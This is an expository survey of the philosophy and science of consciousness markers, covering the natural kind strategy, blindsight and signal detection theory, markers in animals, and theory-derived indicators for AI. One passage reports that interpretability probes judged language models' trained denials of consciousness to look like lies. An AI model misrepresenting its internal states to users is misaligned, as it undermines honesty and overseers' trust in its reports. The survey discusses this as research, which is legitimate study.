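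Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024), in *Animals and the iterative natural kind strategy*, reply that the chart was not meant to rank populations by their distance from humans. They had already grouped close animal relatives with infants and unresponsive patients as neighbours of the consensus cases. But they insist that some populations should carry more weight than others. Researchers associate rapid eye movement sleep with experience only because people who wake from it describe dreams. Without those reports, similar sleep in an octopus would not be a sign of experience. Bayne and colleagues add that if healthy adults deserve priority over everyone else, there are probably reasons to rank the other populations too. Brown and colleagues want to include a wide range of animals but not all of them, so they also have to decide which to leave out, for example whether to include placozoans, which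 are tiny, flat animals without neurons.

A ranking depends on what counts as being close to a human adult. A newborn is closer in ancestry than an octopus, but an adult octopus may be closer in its ability to control its behaviour. Bayne and colleagues want discoveries about consciousness to settle which kind of closeness matters.

The disagreement over patients and animals is smaller than it appears, because each group has different advantages. Some patients recover and describe what they experienced, which no animal can do. Healthy animals are easier to test repeatedly, and a cluster of markers that appeared in distantly related species would be harder to explain as a peculiarity of human brains. Researchers have good reason to study both at once, as long as human reports remain the starting point for interpreting the results.

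### Can consciousness be a natural kind?

Some philosophers argue that the comparison with hepatitis fails. Before anyone knew chemistry, people could use the word "water" for whatever substance fills lakes and rivers. Peter Carruthers argues that words for experience work differently, because people who talk about how a pain feels mean the feeling itself and not some hidden property that underlies it. They use phenomenal concepts, which a person can apply to an experience just by having that experience. If our concept of consciousness is phenomenal, then finding an underlying property may seem to tell us about something other than consciousness.

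Bayne and Shea accept that consciousness is a phenomenal concept but reject Carruthers's conclusion. A person can intend to refer to both a feeling and a natural kind, if the feeling is one. People's intentions may not matter anyway, because if the property they are talking about is a natural kind, scientists can investigate it as one. Carruthers's argument would work only if felt qualities were not natural kinds, which is the point in dispute.

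A related objection is that experience reveals its own nature. Philip Goff argues that people who attend to their pain know exactly what it is. If so, scientists would seem to have no underlying nature to discover. Bayne and Shea reply that someone in pain certainly knows what the pain is like, in the sense of having the experience, but that this does not imply knowing substantial facts about the nature of pain. The only such fact they have found in the literature is Goff's claim that pain is bad, which could be true whether or not pain is a natural kind. Their reply leaves open whether experience reveals anything else, but critics have not yet named a revealed fact that conflicts with the strategy.

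Davoody Beni (2026) argues in *The flawed logic of theory-free natural kind reasoning* that researchers cannot claim to be neutral between theories while relying on inference to the best explanation. The objection is to the version of the strategy that McKilliam proposed in 2024. It applies less to the version that Bayne and colleagues defend, because they expect considerations such as theoretical unification to guide revisions.

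### Starting points and multiple kinds

The philosopher Ian Phillips worries that researchers disagree too much about the signs of consciousness to begin validating markers. For example, researchers who trust reports classify blindsight differently from those who trust accuracy. Phillips thinks that blindsight patients may have degraded conscious vision but be too cautious to report it. He argues that the initial choice of signs could change how many clusters researchers find.

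Bayne and Shea reply that nearly everyone accepts a connection between consciousness and report, intentional action and memory. They add that groups starting from slightly different lists of signs will keep adding new ones, so they may converge on the same underlying kind, if there is one, though they concede that nobody can know this in advance. They also argue that researchers do not start too far apart, because people from different traditions attend the same conferences and publish in the same journals. This evidence is weak because shared conferences and journals can produce agreement for reasons unrelated to the truth, as McKilliam notes in discussing theories of consciousness.

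In the 2025 paper, McKilliam explains why a difference in starting points could persist. Thermometry worked because there was one phenomenon to find. If there are several, repeated correction may carry different groups towards different ones. McKilliam compares this with Newton's method for finding where a curve crosses zero. The method starts with a guess, follows the slope of the curve at that point down to zero, and uses the result as the next guess. For the curve *x*² − 4, which crosses zero at 2 and −2, the improved guess is:

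new guess = *x* − (*x*² − 4) ÷ 2*x*

Suppose two people use Newton's method to solve x² = 4. Starting from 1, the first gets 2.5, 2.05 and 2.0006, approaching 2. The second starts from −1 and approaches −2 just as quickly, so they never agree. Similarly, researchers who give more weight to reports might arrive at global availability or self-monitoring, while those who give more weight to accuracy might arrive at perceptual processing. Agreement within each group would then not show that either had found consciousness.

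Irvine and several others argue that no single natural kind corresponds to the word "consciousness". Bayne and Shea say that if this is right, their strategy cannot work, but that the question is still open. *Consciousness as a natural kind and the methodological puzzle of consciousness* (Taylor, 2022) compares consciousness with jade, a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look alike but have different chemical structures. Even if consciousness were like jade, scientists might not have to abandon the concept, since some useful scientific concepts do not refer to natural kinds.

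Taylor argues that the strategy can fail if consciousness arises from more than one kind of process and researchers have left out a genuine marker. Suppose that consciousness arises both in a global workspace and in local feedback within the visual cortex, but researchers have wrongly excluded every sign of local feedback. Their remaining markers are all effects of the workspace, so they look for new markers among its other effects and never discover that local feedback is conscious too. They will conclude that people are never conscious of anything they cannot access, and following the strategy more carefully will not correct the mistake.

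To show that researchers could leave out a genuine marker, Taylor discusses a task in which people glimpse a word such as "hospital" and then have to complete "hos-" with a different word. Researchers usually assume that people who answer "hospital" did not consciously see it, but some may have seen it without being confident enough to avoid it. People do better at avoiding the glimpsed word when they can earn money for it.

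Taylor's other example is delay conditioning, which researchers excluded as a marker after Clark and Squire's experiments seemed to show that it happens without awareness. Lovibond's group later re-examined how those experiments had decided who was aware, and found otherwise. The group could question the exclusion without first finding an effect of a known conscious mechanism, which suggests a partial answer to Taylor. Scientists can correct such errors by re-examining why they rejected a marker, though this does not help with markers whose rejection nobody thinks to question.

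## Whether markers track experience or only information processing

Trace conditioning shows that an animal can hold a signal in memory across a gap, the global effect shows that a brain has tracked a pattern, and a response to a command shows that a patient understood it. Critics object that even a marker that passed every reliability check would show only that some cognitive function like these is present, leaving open whether the animal or patient feels anything. *Insect Consciousness* gives as the reason that knowledge enables particular kinds of behaviour, so even a robot can arguably have it, whereas subjective experience has no specific functional definition.

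Probabilities make the objection more precise. Suppose that a marker is relevant to consciousness only because it indicates a function. Then:

P(conscious, given the marker) = P(conscious, given the function) × P(function, given the marker) + P(conscious, without the function) × P(no function, given the marker)

Suppose a researcher thinks that a creature with a certain function has a 0.6 probability of being conscious and a creature without it 0.05. If a marker makes it 90 per cent certain that a creature has the function, the probability that the creature is conscious is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 0.55. Even a flawless test for the function could raise this only to 0.6, because the limit comes from the researcher's view of how function and experience are related. Defenders and critics of markers disagree about whether evidence can change that view.

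### Chalmers's bridging principles

In *On the Search for the Neural Correlate of Consciousness*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1998) imagined a consciousness meter that would show what a person was experiencing. Such a meter would make it easy to find the neural correlate of consciousness, but Chalmers thinks there are principled reasons why nobody can build one. Researchers therefore rely on what he calls pre-experimental bridging principles, which are rules for inferring what a system experiences from what it does.

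The most common principle is that people are conscious of what they say they are conscious of. People experience more than they mention, so Chalmers extends the principle to whatever they could report. Researchers need a broader principle for monkeys, which cannot describe their experiences. Nikos Logothetis and his colleagues trained monkeys to press bars to show which image they saw during binocular rivalry. Chalmers would suspect an unconscious connection if a monkey could press a bar for a red light but do nothing else with the information, but he would call the information conscious if the monkey could use it in many kinds of response. His general principle is that information is conscious when it is directly available for global control of behaviour.

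He then reconstructs the search for the neural correlate in three steps:

1. Consciousness goes with global availability (the bridging principle).
2. Global availability goes with neural process N (the experimental finding).
3. Therefore, consciousness goes with neural process N.

Only the second step comes from experiments. Any correlate researchers find this way will therefore be a mechanism of global availability, because that is what they searched for. Chalmers says this almost forces researchers to accept some of the ideas behind global workspace theory. If he is right, part of the theory's success comes from the method, and that part is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks.

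He also warns against using a neural correlate as a consciousness meter. Process N counts as a correlate because it accompanies the function, so it is unclear what N would show in a system without the function. In his extreme example, rhythmic activity at 40 cycles per second in a test tube would almost certainly not be conscious. The same warning applies to a high complexity score in a patient who never responds.

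Supporters of the natural kind strategy reject the idea that the original criterion must always take priority. They point out that doctors first found viruses through signs of illness, but virus tests eventually corrected diagnoses based on those signs. Chalmers allows that researchers may refine their bridging principles as experiments proceed, although he denies that they can test the principles directly. So his argument shows that every study of consciousness needs a starting assumption, but not that researchers must keep it.

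Lindsey and colleagues recently found something like a global workspace inside the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, although its architecture had no separate workspace and its training did not explicitly promote one. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They think a conscious machine should have a workspace that makes information globally available and lets the machine monitor itself. People who do not share that view can accept the finding as a description of how the model handles information without taking it as evidence about whether the model is conscious.

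### Experience beyond report

If people can have experiences that they cannot report, then a principle based on availability will miss some of them. Block's *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* asks how anyone could tell whether there is experience inside a mental module, a specialised system whose inner workings the rest of the mind cannot inspect. Researchers could find the neural basis of experience in people who are certain of what they see, and then look for it inside the module. They would first have to decide whether that basis includes the machinery that lets people notice and report their experiences, since the brains of the people they studied also contain it.

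*Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress*, an essay by the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau in The Transmitter, describes a person who glances at a licence plate. She cannot recall all the characters, but she can report some of them if a cue tells her which to focus on. Some researchers infer that she experienced them all, but her answers would be the same if her brain had stored the characters unconsciously and the cue had made a few of them conscious.

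Mudrik and colleagues argued in 2025 that Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness is confused, and that consciousness requires both. Phillips, in *In defense of a distinction*, replies that nobody can refute Block by redefining "consciousness". Phillips also corrects a common misreading by Cohen and Dennett, among others, who object that a state with no possible influence on behaviour cannot be conscious. Block claims only that people can have experiences they cannot reason about or report. Such experiences might still affect behaviour in other ways, so researchers could look for markers of them that do not depend on report.

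Unreportable experience would be a serious problem for experiments on healthy adults. If people had experiences on the trials they call "unseen", the contrastive method would be comparing two kinds of experience. *The measurement of consciousness* (Gamez, 2014) therefore explicitly assumes that every conscious state during an experiment is available for report, whether or not the person reports it. Gamez allows that unreportable experience may well occur outside experiments, and that experimental results could help predict where.

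In *Psychology, Neuroscience, and the Consciousness Dilemma*, Balog doubts that experiments could ever settle whether experience always comes with cognitive access. If the concept of experience already includes access, there is nothing to test, and if it does not, Balog argues that no evidence can answer the question. The marker method can proceed without an answer as long as the two usually occur together, but researchers should hesitate to infer that a being without access has no experience.

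### The case that current markers track processing

Vincent Taschereau-Dumouchel, Jun Seo Hwang, Lau and Joseph LeDoux raised the opposite worry, that processing can occur without experience, in *The Ethical Impasse of Current Consciousness Science* (*Neuron*, 2026). They write in the abstract that most strong claims about consciousness in animals, fetuses, organoids and AI rest on markers of a general capacity for information processing. They take no position on whether any of these beings are conscious.

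Their argument starts with experiments on people. The Brighter Side of News' *As AI systems evolve could they really become conscious?* describes their objection that masking, binocular rivalry and faint stimuli may weaken the brain's processing of a stimulus along with the experience of it. Lau and Richard Passingham tried to remove this confound in 2006 by matching performance. The new paper extends the objection to the markers that researchers then look for in other beings.

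The four also accuse the field of a double standard. A photodiode, a simple electronic light sensor, can detect a signal near threshold, and engineers can train neural networks to behave flexibly. Many people who accept such abilities as signs of consciousness in animals will not accept them in machines. The photodiode is a good reason not to treat detection alone as a marker, but it has less force against a cluster of demanding abilities, which no photodiode has. Neural networks are a harder case, because anyone who accepts flexible learning as evidence of consciousness in a bee must either accept it as some evidence in a machine or explain what makes the machine different.

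Lau had made a similar case against the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness of 2024, whose signatories saw strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds. The declaration's evidence mostly concerned learning, memory and problem-solving. Lau pointed out that decapitated insects and even plants show some signs of learning. Jonathan Birch, one of the declaration's writers, answered that phenomenal consciousness and the capacity for flexible behaviour are different concepts but may turn out to be identical or closely related. Lau replies that one is already known to occur without the other, and the main evidence is blindsight.

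Taschereau-Dumouchel and colleagues want researchers to focus on conditions like blindsight, in which patients seem to process information without being aware of it. In hemispatial neglect, for example, brain damage leaves patients unaware of things on one side of space, although information from that side sometimes influences their decisions. The group also mentions amnesia, in which patients learn from events they cannot consciously recall, and operations that divide the two halves of the brain. An ability is a poor marker if it survives in the region a patient is unaware of, and a better one if it fails there even though the patient still processes the stimulus well.

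### Blindsight

Blindsight follows damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive most visual information. Much of the evidence comes from one patient, known as GY. A traffic accident at the age of eight destroyed almost all of his left primary visual cortex, and he reported losing all vision to his right. When researchers flashed a bright spot there, he consistently said he had not seen it. Yet when they made him choose between alternatives, he could tell the direction of movement almost perfectly in some conditions and distinguish emotional expressions on faces. Another patient, DB, could tell an X from an O on the side where he reported seeing nothing.

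Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, rejects the usual conclusion that these patients discriminate things without any awareness of them. He argues that they have severely degraded conscious vision and are very reluctant to describe it as seeing. His argument uses signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell a stimulus from background noise (sensitivity, written *d*′) from how much evidence the person needs before saying "yes" (the criterion, written *c*). In a common version of the theory:

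"yes" when a stimulus is present = Φ(*d*′ ÷ 2 − *c*)

"yes" when no stimulus is present = Φ(−*d*′ ÷ 2 − *c*)

correct choice between two intervals = Φ(*d*′ ÷ √2)

Here Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. The criterion does not appear in the third formula, because a person who has to say which of two intervals contained a stimulus can simply pick the one with the stronger signal. When Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey measured GY's criterion in 1998, they got 1.867, where 0 would mean no bias. With that criterion, the formulas give these results:

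| Sensitivity (*d*′) | Says "yes" to a stimulus | Says "yes" to nothing | Picks the right interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% | 76% |
| 2 | 19% | 0.2% | 92% |

A person with a single weak signal and a cautious criterion could therefore deny seeing almost every stimulus and still guess well. Phillips and Block (2016) discuss this problem of the criterion, which also cast doubt on much early research on unconscious perception in healthy people.

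Azzopardi and Cowey found that GY's two kinds of answer fitted this pattern for moving stimuli. For stationary stimuli, he chose the correct interval more often than his "yes" and "no" answers predicted, which many researchers take as evidence of unconscious information. Phillips prefers an explanation that Azzopardi and Cowey later suggested themselves. If GY's criterion shifts from trial to trial, the shifts will make him look less sensitive than he is when he answers "yes" or "no", but they won't affect his choices between intervals.

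Lawrence Weiskrantz, who led much of the early research on blindsight, objected that patients can perform equally well on both sides of the visual field while reporting awareness on only one. Phillips answers that equal performance does not imply equal vision, since a colour-blind driver can tell which traffic light is lit from its position. He makes a related point about Lau and Passingham's experiment with healthy people. At the shorter delay between target and mask, the two blended into one object, and people could work out the target from the blend without feeling they had seen it. At the longer delay, they saw two objects. Other researchers say they have reproduced the effect with stimuli that look more alike.

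In another experiment, GY had to say where a striped patch had not appeared. When a high-contrast patch appeared on his blind side, he wrongly picked its location 62 per cent of the time, about as often as he picked it when asked where the patch was (64 per cent). Navindra Persaud and Cowey concluded that he could not have perceived it consciously. Phillips supposes that GY followed a natural rule of picking the stronger signal unless he was sure he had seen the patch. With a cautious criterion, he would hardly ever be sure. The same doubt applies to the monkeys that chose the wrong treasure chest after a masked star, since they may have seen the star too dimly to act on the task's rule.

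Phillips also has positive evidence. GY could tell red patches from blue ones 92 per cent of the time, but only 48 per cent of the time if he opened his eyes after they had appeared. He seems to have detected sudden changes that stood out to different degrees, rather than colours. This fits his descriptions, in which he compared a moving stimulus to a black shadow on a black background and said his awareness of some faint stimuli should score "minus one or minus two". As Phillips remarks, unawareness does not come in degrees, so some of what GY called unawareness was probably very dim awareness.

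Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, accept that Phillips can explain some of the studies and that some patients have some awareness of some stimuli. But they think his account does not easily explain several key findings taken together, and that a shift in criterion may itself be a change in perception. They consider the important finding to be that awareness can be much more impaired than visual sensitivity, even if some awareness remains.

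This claim seems safer, and it is enough for research on markers, because researchers can compare abilities between more and less aware vision as long as they match sensitivity. But blindsight then no longer shows that sophisticated processing can occur with no experience at all. If Phillips is right, blindsight gives the critics no counterexample to markers based on deliberate discrimination. Neglect raises a similar difficulty. When something on their left influences patients' later decisions without their noticing it, they may have no experience of it, or a faint experience that they do not attend to.

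### What experience might explain

Defenders of markers usually answer the objection that markers track only information processing by appealing to inference to the best explanation, which the method relies on. Doctors reason the same way when they infer a past infection, which they cannot observe, because it explains the symptoms better than anything else.

The method's weak point is whether experience adds anything to the explanation of a marker. A critic can say that a bee crosses a time gap because it remembers the odour, without appealing to experience. Defenders need human evidence that awareness makes a difference even when people have the same information about a stimulus. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, reviewed experiments that matched performance on a direct test of the stimulus or used another design to rule out a simple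 difference in signal strength. Awareness was most clearly linked to control of attention in relation to the stimulus, with narrower evidence for a link to judging one's own performance. People could connect a simple feature with its location, and retrieve it, without awareness.

These results strengthen the case for some markers and weaken it for others. They also partly answer the complaint that studies of awareness confuse it with processing in general. But Thorat and Chopra caution that a strong signal might trigger both awareness and better control, so the experiments do not prove that awareness causes the control.

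In *Three propositions about conscious experience and their implications for theories of consciousness*, White argues that no such result could show that experience itself causes behavior. White separates information, such as the redness of a patch, from the fact that the information is conscious. When a person remembers or reports a red patch, information about it has reached the brain's systems for memory or speech, and White thinks this fully explains the person's behavior. On this view, a system exactly like a human brain but with no conscious information would behave the same way. White leaves open whether experience has a function, but demands that researchers show what difference it makes.

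This comes close to epiphenomenalism, and Birch objects that epiphenomenalism makes it hard to explain why experience and report match. He suggests that experience and function may instead be identical. If they are, White's unconscious copy of a brain is impossible, just as a copy of a glass of water could not have all its molecules but no water. White's thought experiment assumes that experience and function are separate, so it cannot establish that they are.

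Markers could still be evidence of experience if epiphenomenalism, the view that experience has no effects, were true. Gamez assumes only that experience depends on the brain according to natural laws and that reports correlate with experience, not that experience causes the reports. Defenders of markers could no longer infer experience as the best explanation of behaviour, but they could still argue that a process that produces experience in humans probably also produces it in another animal. They would need to know which process matters, and behaviour alone would be weaker evidence of that.

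### The same objection applied to humans

If the gap between function and experience invalidated markers in animals, it would also invalidate consciousness research on people. When a volunteer says "I saw a face", the statement shows that information about the face reached the speech system. Researchers treat it as evidence of experience because they accept a bridging principle that links reports to experience, and Chalmers stresses that they rely on such a principle whatever they think consciousness is. Lau and his colleagues rely on the same principle when they take blindsight patients' denials as evidence of missing experience. Phillips disputes those denials, so the cases that Lau and his colleagues hope will replace doubtful markers also depend on a doubtful assumption.

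Critics can reply that some assumptions are safer than others. Adults know from their own case that reports usually go with experience, and other adults have very similar brains. Inferring experience from a bee's learning is a larger step. This is a good reason to give human reports more weight, but the objection then becomes a claim about how strong the evidence is, which defenders of the marker method can accept.

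*Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (Love, 2026) concludes that no amount of scientific evidence can settle whether humans, animals or machines are conscious, a conclusion most critics avoid. Science describes the world from no particular point of view, while experience exists only from the point of view of whoever has it. Love argues that people who confidently deny consciousness to AI therefore make the same mistake as people who confidently attribute it. Even in pain research, no biological measure can prove or disprove that another person is in pain, and self-report remains the gold standard.

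Love's argument works well against anyone who expects proof, but less well against markers, which only have to raise or lower a probability. Love agrees that we infer other people's consciousness from their behaviour. If that inference gives us good reason to believe that they are conscious, then the privacy of experience does not by itself make outside evidence worthless.

### Mazor on rationalisation

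Bridging principles leave room for motives to influence what researchers believe. Mazor (2026), in *Consciousness science as a marketplace of rationalizations*, argues that the field is vulnerable to rationalization for two reasons. People tend to care more about beings they think have experiences, so they have a motive to deny consciousness to beings they treat badly. And no evidence can prove whether a fish, for example, has a point of view, so there is little to stop a convenient theory from succeeding.

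Mazor was commenting on a theory by Stephen Fleming and Matthias Michel, who link conscious vision to the ability to see far ahead and plan. They trace this ability to animals' move onto land about 400 million years ago. The theory implies that most fish have no conscious visual experience, a conclusion that suits people who eat fish. Descartes openly acknowledged a similar benefit of his own view, writing that regarding animals as unconscious machines absolved people of any crime in killing them. In a 2012 experiment, participants attributed less of a mind to sheep and cows if they expected to eat meat afterwards than if they expected to eat fruit. Mazor sees a possible modern parallel in theories that restrict consciousness to living things, which have gained support just as people have begun to worry about the moral consequences of conscious AI.

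None of this shows that the theories are false, and Mazor says there may be good reasons to favour them. Mazor also does not accuse scientists of dishonesty, since the effect can arise from what journals, funders and readers find attractive. The pressure can also work in the other direction. Lau suspects that a change in the cultural mood has made scientists more willing to declare animals conscious, and someone who loves a pet or enjoys talking to a chatbot has a motive to believe it has feelings. Researchers could limit both pressures by stating their bridging principle, and the result that would count against consciousness, before they know which animals or machines will pass.

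## Carrying markers from humans to animals and artificial systems

Researchers find and test most markers in people and then use them as evidence about other populations, a step called transfer. A bridging principle that holds for adult humans may fail for an octopus or a computer, because the marker may track only the human way of being conscious. An octopus without the marker might still be conscious in some other way, and a machine might have the marker without being conscious.

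### Bottle openers and snails

Branding gives the example of someone who wants to know how bottle openers work but studies only the double-winged kind, which pulls the cork up with a screw. This person concludes that having a screw is a marker of the ability to open bottles. A dinner guest then arrives with an opener that has no screw and pumps air beneath the cork. The theory implies that this device can't open bottles, but the guest uses it to open the chardonnay.

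The theorist overlooked multiple realisation, which means that different mechanisms can do the same job. With bottle openers, the theorist can fix this by trying every gadget on a bottle, sorting the ones that work into types and finding out how each type works. Researchers cannot do this with consciousness. To build a theory that covers every kind of conscious being, they would need to know which beings are conscious, but they seem to need the theory to know that. Branding calls this circle the Distribution Catch-22.

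Schwitzgebel's garden snail raises the same difficulty, because evidence from humans does not show how similar to us an animal must be for the same conclusions to apply, and the snail cannot report whether it is conscious. The philosopher Jesse Prinz accepts this limit on his own theory. He holds that people become conscious of something when attention makes a perceptual representation of it, at a level between raw features and abstract categories, available to working memory. Because his evidence comes mostly from people, he treats the theory as an account of animals like us. He thinks mammals, birds and even insects may share this process. If reptiles or octopuses lack it, he thinks we cannot know whether they are conscious in another way.

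The Catch-22 is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete theory of consciousness before judging whether any animal is conscious. It is less serious for the marker method, which needs only evidence that changes the probability of consciousness. But anyone who uses a marker still has to explain why it should change that probability for a snail as it does for a person.

### Learning what produces the markers

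Bayne and Shea answer with a comparison from chemistry. For a long time, people encountered nitrogen only as a gas, so being a gas might have seemed essential to it. Once chemists learned what gives nitrogen its properties, they could see that it is a gas only because of ordinary temperatures and pressures. In colder conditions it is a liquid.

Consciousness researchers might likewise learn which markers are essential and which are accidents of human biology. Suppose they find a kind of information processing that causes the markers to occur together in people. They might then see that a certain type of neuron matters only because mammalian brains use it for that processing. If a bird's brain did the same processing with other cells, its lack of those neurons would no longer be evidence that the bird isn't conscious.

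Bayne and Shea admit that their strategy could produce a good way of diagnosing consciousness in mammals but leave researchers with little idea of what to say about crustaceans. Chemists could cool a flask of nitrogen and see whether it became a liquid, but nobody can check in the same way whether a crab with the right kind of processing feels anything.

Infants pose less of a problem. Some features of adult pain are missing in babies, but Bayne and Shea think it unlikely that babies are conscious by a different mechanism, since development would then have to replace one way of being conscious with another. If a kind of information processing unites the markers, researchers can ask whether a computer does it. If the markers depend on something found only in living things, whether a computer could be conscious becomes a question like whether life could exist without organic chemistry, which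 researchers cannot settle with this strategy alone.

### Inference by structured analogy

Scientists usually attribute consciousness to other beings by inference to the best explanation or by analogy. In *Extrapolating other consciousnesses*, Negro and Mudrik argue that neither method is enough alone.

Someone who says that experience best explains an octopus's behaviour needs a reason to prefer that explanation to an unconscious mechanism. The reason usually comes from humans, in whom experience helps to explain similar behaviour. But this assumes that the human explanation also holds for octopuses, which is the point in question. Philosophers call this problem the extrapolator's circle.

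Analogy avoids the circle by starting from observed similarities, but it does not show which differences matter. Negro and Mudrik mention a programme that reduced malnutrition in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Bangladesh was similar in many ways, but the programme did not succeed there because families divided responsibility for children's food differently, which the planners had not considered.

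Negro and Mudrik combine the two kinds of reasoning in what they call analogical abduction:

1. Humans have certain observable features.
2. The other system has similar features.
3. A good model of humans links these features to experience by explanation, not just by correlation.
4. If the other system is conscious, the same link would account for its features.
5. No other hypothesis accounts for them as well.
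6. So the other system is probably conscious.

The similarity must be structural. An animal's parts must be related to one another in the way that matters for experience according to the human model, so having a few parts that resemble parts of a human brain is not enough. Researchers guided by the workspace theory, for example, would look for specialised systems that compete for a limited shared store and can all use what it holds. They could ignore differences in brain shape or cell type.

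The explanation in step 3 can run in either direction. A researcher who starts from behaviour supposes that experience helps to cause it, while one who starts from a brain mechanism supposes that the mechanism produces the experience. Inferring experience from a mechanism is like predicting on a freezing morning that the car will not start, because the cold would be the best explanation if it didn't.

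The argument depends mostly on step 5, which evolutionary reasoning sometimes supports. Negro and Mudrik follow the philosopher Elliott Sober in counting the evolutionary changes that each hypothesis requires. If people and chimpanzees share an ability that accompanies consciousness in people, the simplest explanation is that a common ancestor evolved both together. The alternative requires an extra change, after which the ability worked consciously in one lineage and unconsciously in the other.

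This argument is much weaker for octopuses. If complex learning evolved separately in their ancestors and ours, it evolved twice whether or not octopuses are conscious, so counting evolutionary changes doesn't favour either hypothesis.

Negro and Mudrik also concede that nobody knows how much similarity is enough. Given the current science, they think such arguments justify proposing and testing the hypothesis that an animal is conscious, but not accepting it as true. They add that a weakly supported hypothesis may still justify precautions. Negro has since applied the approach to fetuses in *An analogical abductive argument to assess fetal consciousness* (2026).

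### Why a machine's talk about feelings is weak evidence

Artificial systems are the hardest case for this kind of reasoning. They share no evolutionary history with us, so Sober's argument does not apply to them. Philosophers also disagree more sharply about whether a computer could be conscious than about whether an animal could. Engineers also design or train machines to do many of the things that serve as markers in people.

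Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing. People often write about pain, loneliness and the taste of coffee, so a model that predicts their words well will produce such sentences too. Suppose that in some conversation a model would write "I feel lonely" 90 per cent of the time whether or not it was conscious. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the sentence would not be evidence for or against consciousness.

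A model's denials that it is conscious are no better as evidence than its claims to be. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* explains that companies make their models deny being conscious to avoid upsetting customers. A model's answers therefore reflect a conflict between imitating people and following the company's instructions. Researchers have tested the answers with a kind of lie detector that examines a model's internal activity, and found that claims to be conscious looked honest and denials looked like lies. Astral Codex Ten doubts that this settles much, because the internal signs may also come from copying human text.

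Children also learn to talk about feelings from other people, but we have reasons besides their words to think they feel pain. Babies cry before they can speak, and their brains are much like those of adults who report pain. A language model's words about feelings have no such independent support.

Training on human text is therefore a defeater, a fact about a system that cancels the inference from a marker to consciousness. It removes one reason to think the model is conscious but leaves open whether it is.

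The problem extends beyond speech. Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, cite Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. If developers train a model on the tasks in a test for consciousness, passing the test shows mainly that the training worked.

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed two tests for consciousness that are meant to rule out imitation. Negro and Mudrik list both as hypothetical C-tests. In one, engineers would train a system on data that contain nothing about the philosophy of consciousness and see whether it began to speculate about the subject on its own. Deciding what to remove is hard because even novels are full of people who wonder what others feel. If such language were removed too, the system might be unable to express any feelings it had.

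In Schneider's other proposal, surgeons would replace part of a volunteer's brain, such as an area that handles colour, with a silicon chip that does the same job. If the volunteer still experienced colour, silicon could presumably support consciousness. But a chip that did exactly the same job would send the same signals to the rest of the brain, including the parts that produce speech, so the volunteer would report seeing colour whether or not the experience had survived.

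### Indicators drawn from theories

Because behaviour is easy to imitate, many researchers examine how AI systems work internally instead. Patrick Butlin and Robert Long led a 2023 report on how to do this, written with 17 other researchers. Its central idea, as Simon and Long (2023) summarised it in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*, is that leading theories of consciousness supply "fairly clear indicators" that researchers can look for in AI systems. A journal version by Butlin, Long and colleagues, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, appeared online in 2025 and in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026.

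To derive an indicator, researchers restate the main claim of a theory of human consciousness in terms of information processing, then ask what a machine would need to process information that way. Under the workspace theory, for example, it would need specialised systems, a central store for selected information, and a mechanism that makes the store's contents available to all the systems.

Other indicators come from theories of feedback within perception, of a system's representations of its own mental states, and of its model of its own attention. Butlin, Long and colleagues add indicators based on prediction, agency and having a body. No single indicator is decisive, but each one present in a system raises the probability that the system is conscious, and each one absent may lower it.

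Researchers can use the method without deciding which theory is true, and a chatbot does not have a workspace just because it talks about one. But the method relies on a working assumption, computational functionalism, which Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) describe in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* as the view that computational organisation determines consciousness. If this view is true, a computer that carries out the right computation is conscious, whatever it is made of.

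The assumption is ambiguous, because "the right computation" has at least two meanings. It can mean giving the right outputs for given inputs, or doing so by a particular method. For example, two programs can sort the same list by different methods. One might repeatedly swap neighbouring items, while the other splits the list, sorts the pieces and merges them. If consciousness depends only on which outputs a system gives for which inputs, a sufficiently good imitation of a person would be conscious, but if it depends on the method, the imitation might not be. The indicator method needs the second meaning, since it looks for particular internal arrangements.

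Campero and colleagues classify 14 objections to the idea that computers could be conscious by where they apply and how much they rule out. Some concern what computers can compute at all. Others are compatible with the mind being a kind of computation but add conditions, such as that the processing must be analogue (continuously varying) or happen at a certain speed. According to others, consciousness depends on electromagnetic fields, living tissue or quantum effects.

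Someone can reject computational functionalism and still think that computers could be conscious. They might think, for example, that consciousness needs a certain physical arrangement of causes that engineers could build into a digital chip. Someone can also accept computational functionalism but hold that the computation has to be analogue, so that no digital computer could perform it.

Assuming computational functionalism also limits how much the indicators can show, just as a researcher's view of how function relates to experience limits what a flawless test for a function can show. Someone who gives computational functionalism a probability of 0.3, and thinks no digital machine could be conscious if it is false, cannot give more than a 0.3 probability that a digital machine is conscious, even if it has every indicator.

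Palminteri and Wu accept computational functionalism but object to testing machines for consciousness by checking whether they carry out the right computation. That check requires an agreed account of the computation and a machine whose workings researchers can inspect. Theorists disagree about the computation, and language models have billions of parameters whose combined effect nobody can simply read off. Palminteri and Wu point out that scientists inferred the human mind's computations from behaviour rather than by inspecting them, and they want researchers to treat machines in the same way.

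On this view, researchers should combine a machine's behaviour with a prior probability that it is conscious, based on everything else they know about it. The prior is very high for Neanderthals because their bodies were so like ours, even though nobody has observed their behaviour. It is low for language models, which are physically unlike every known conscious being. Fluent conversation was strong evidence of consciousness when only conscious beings could produce it, but it becomes weaker evidence as chatbots multiply and people learn how they work.

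This is a fair warning against treating any indicator as a requirement. It applies less to the journal version of the method, in which indicators only raise or lower the probability of consciousness. The alternative is also vulnerable to imitation, and Palminteri and Wu concede that it is hard to say which behaviour would be revealing in a language model. *Consciousness indicators, mimicry, and internal variants* (Butlin, Bayne and colleagues, 2026) returns to the problem of mimicry from the perspective of the indicator method.

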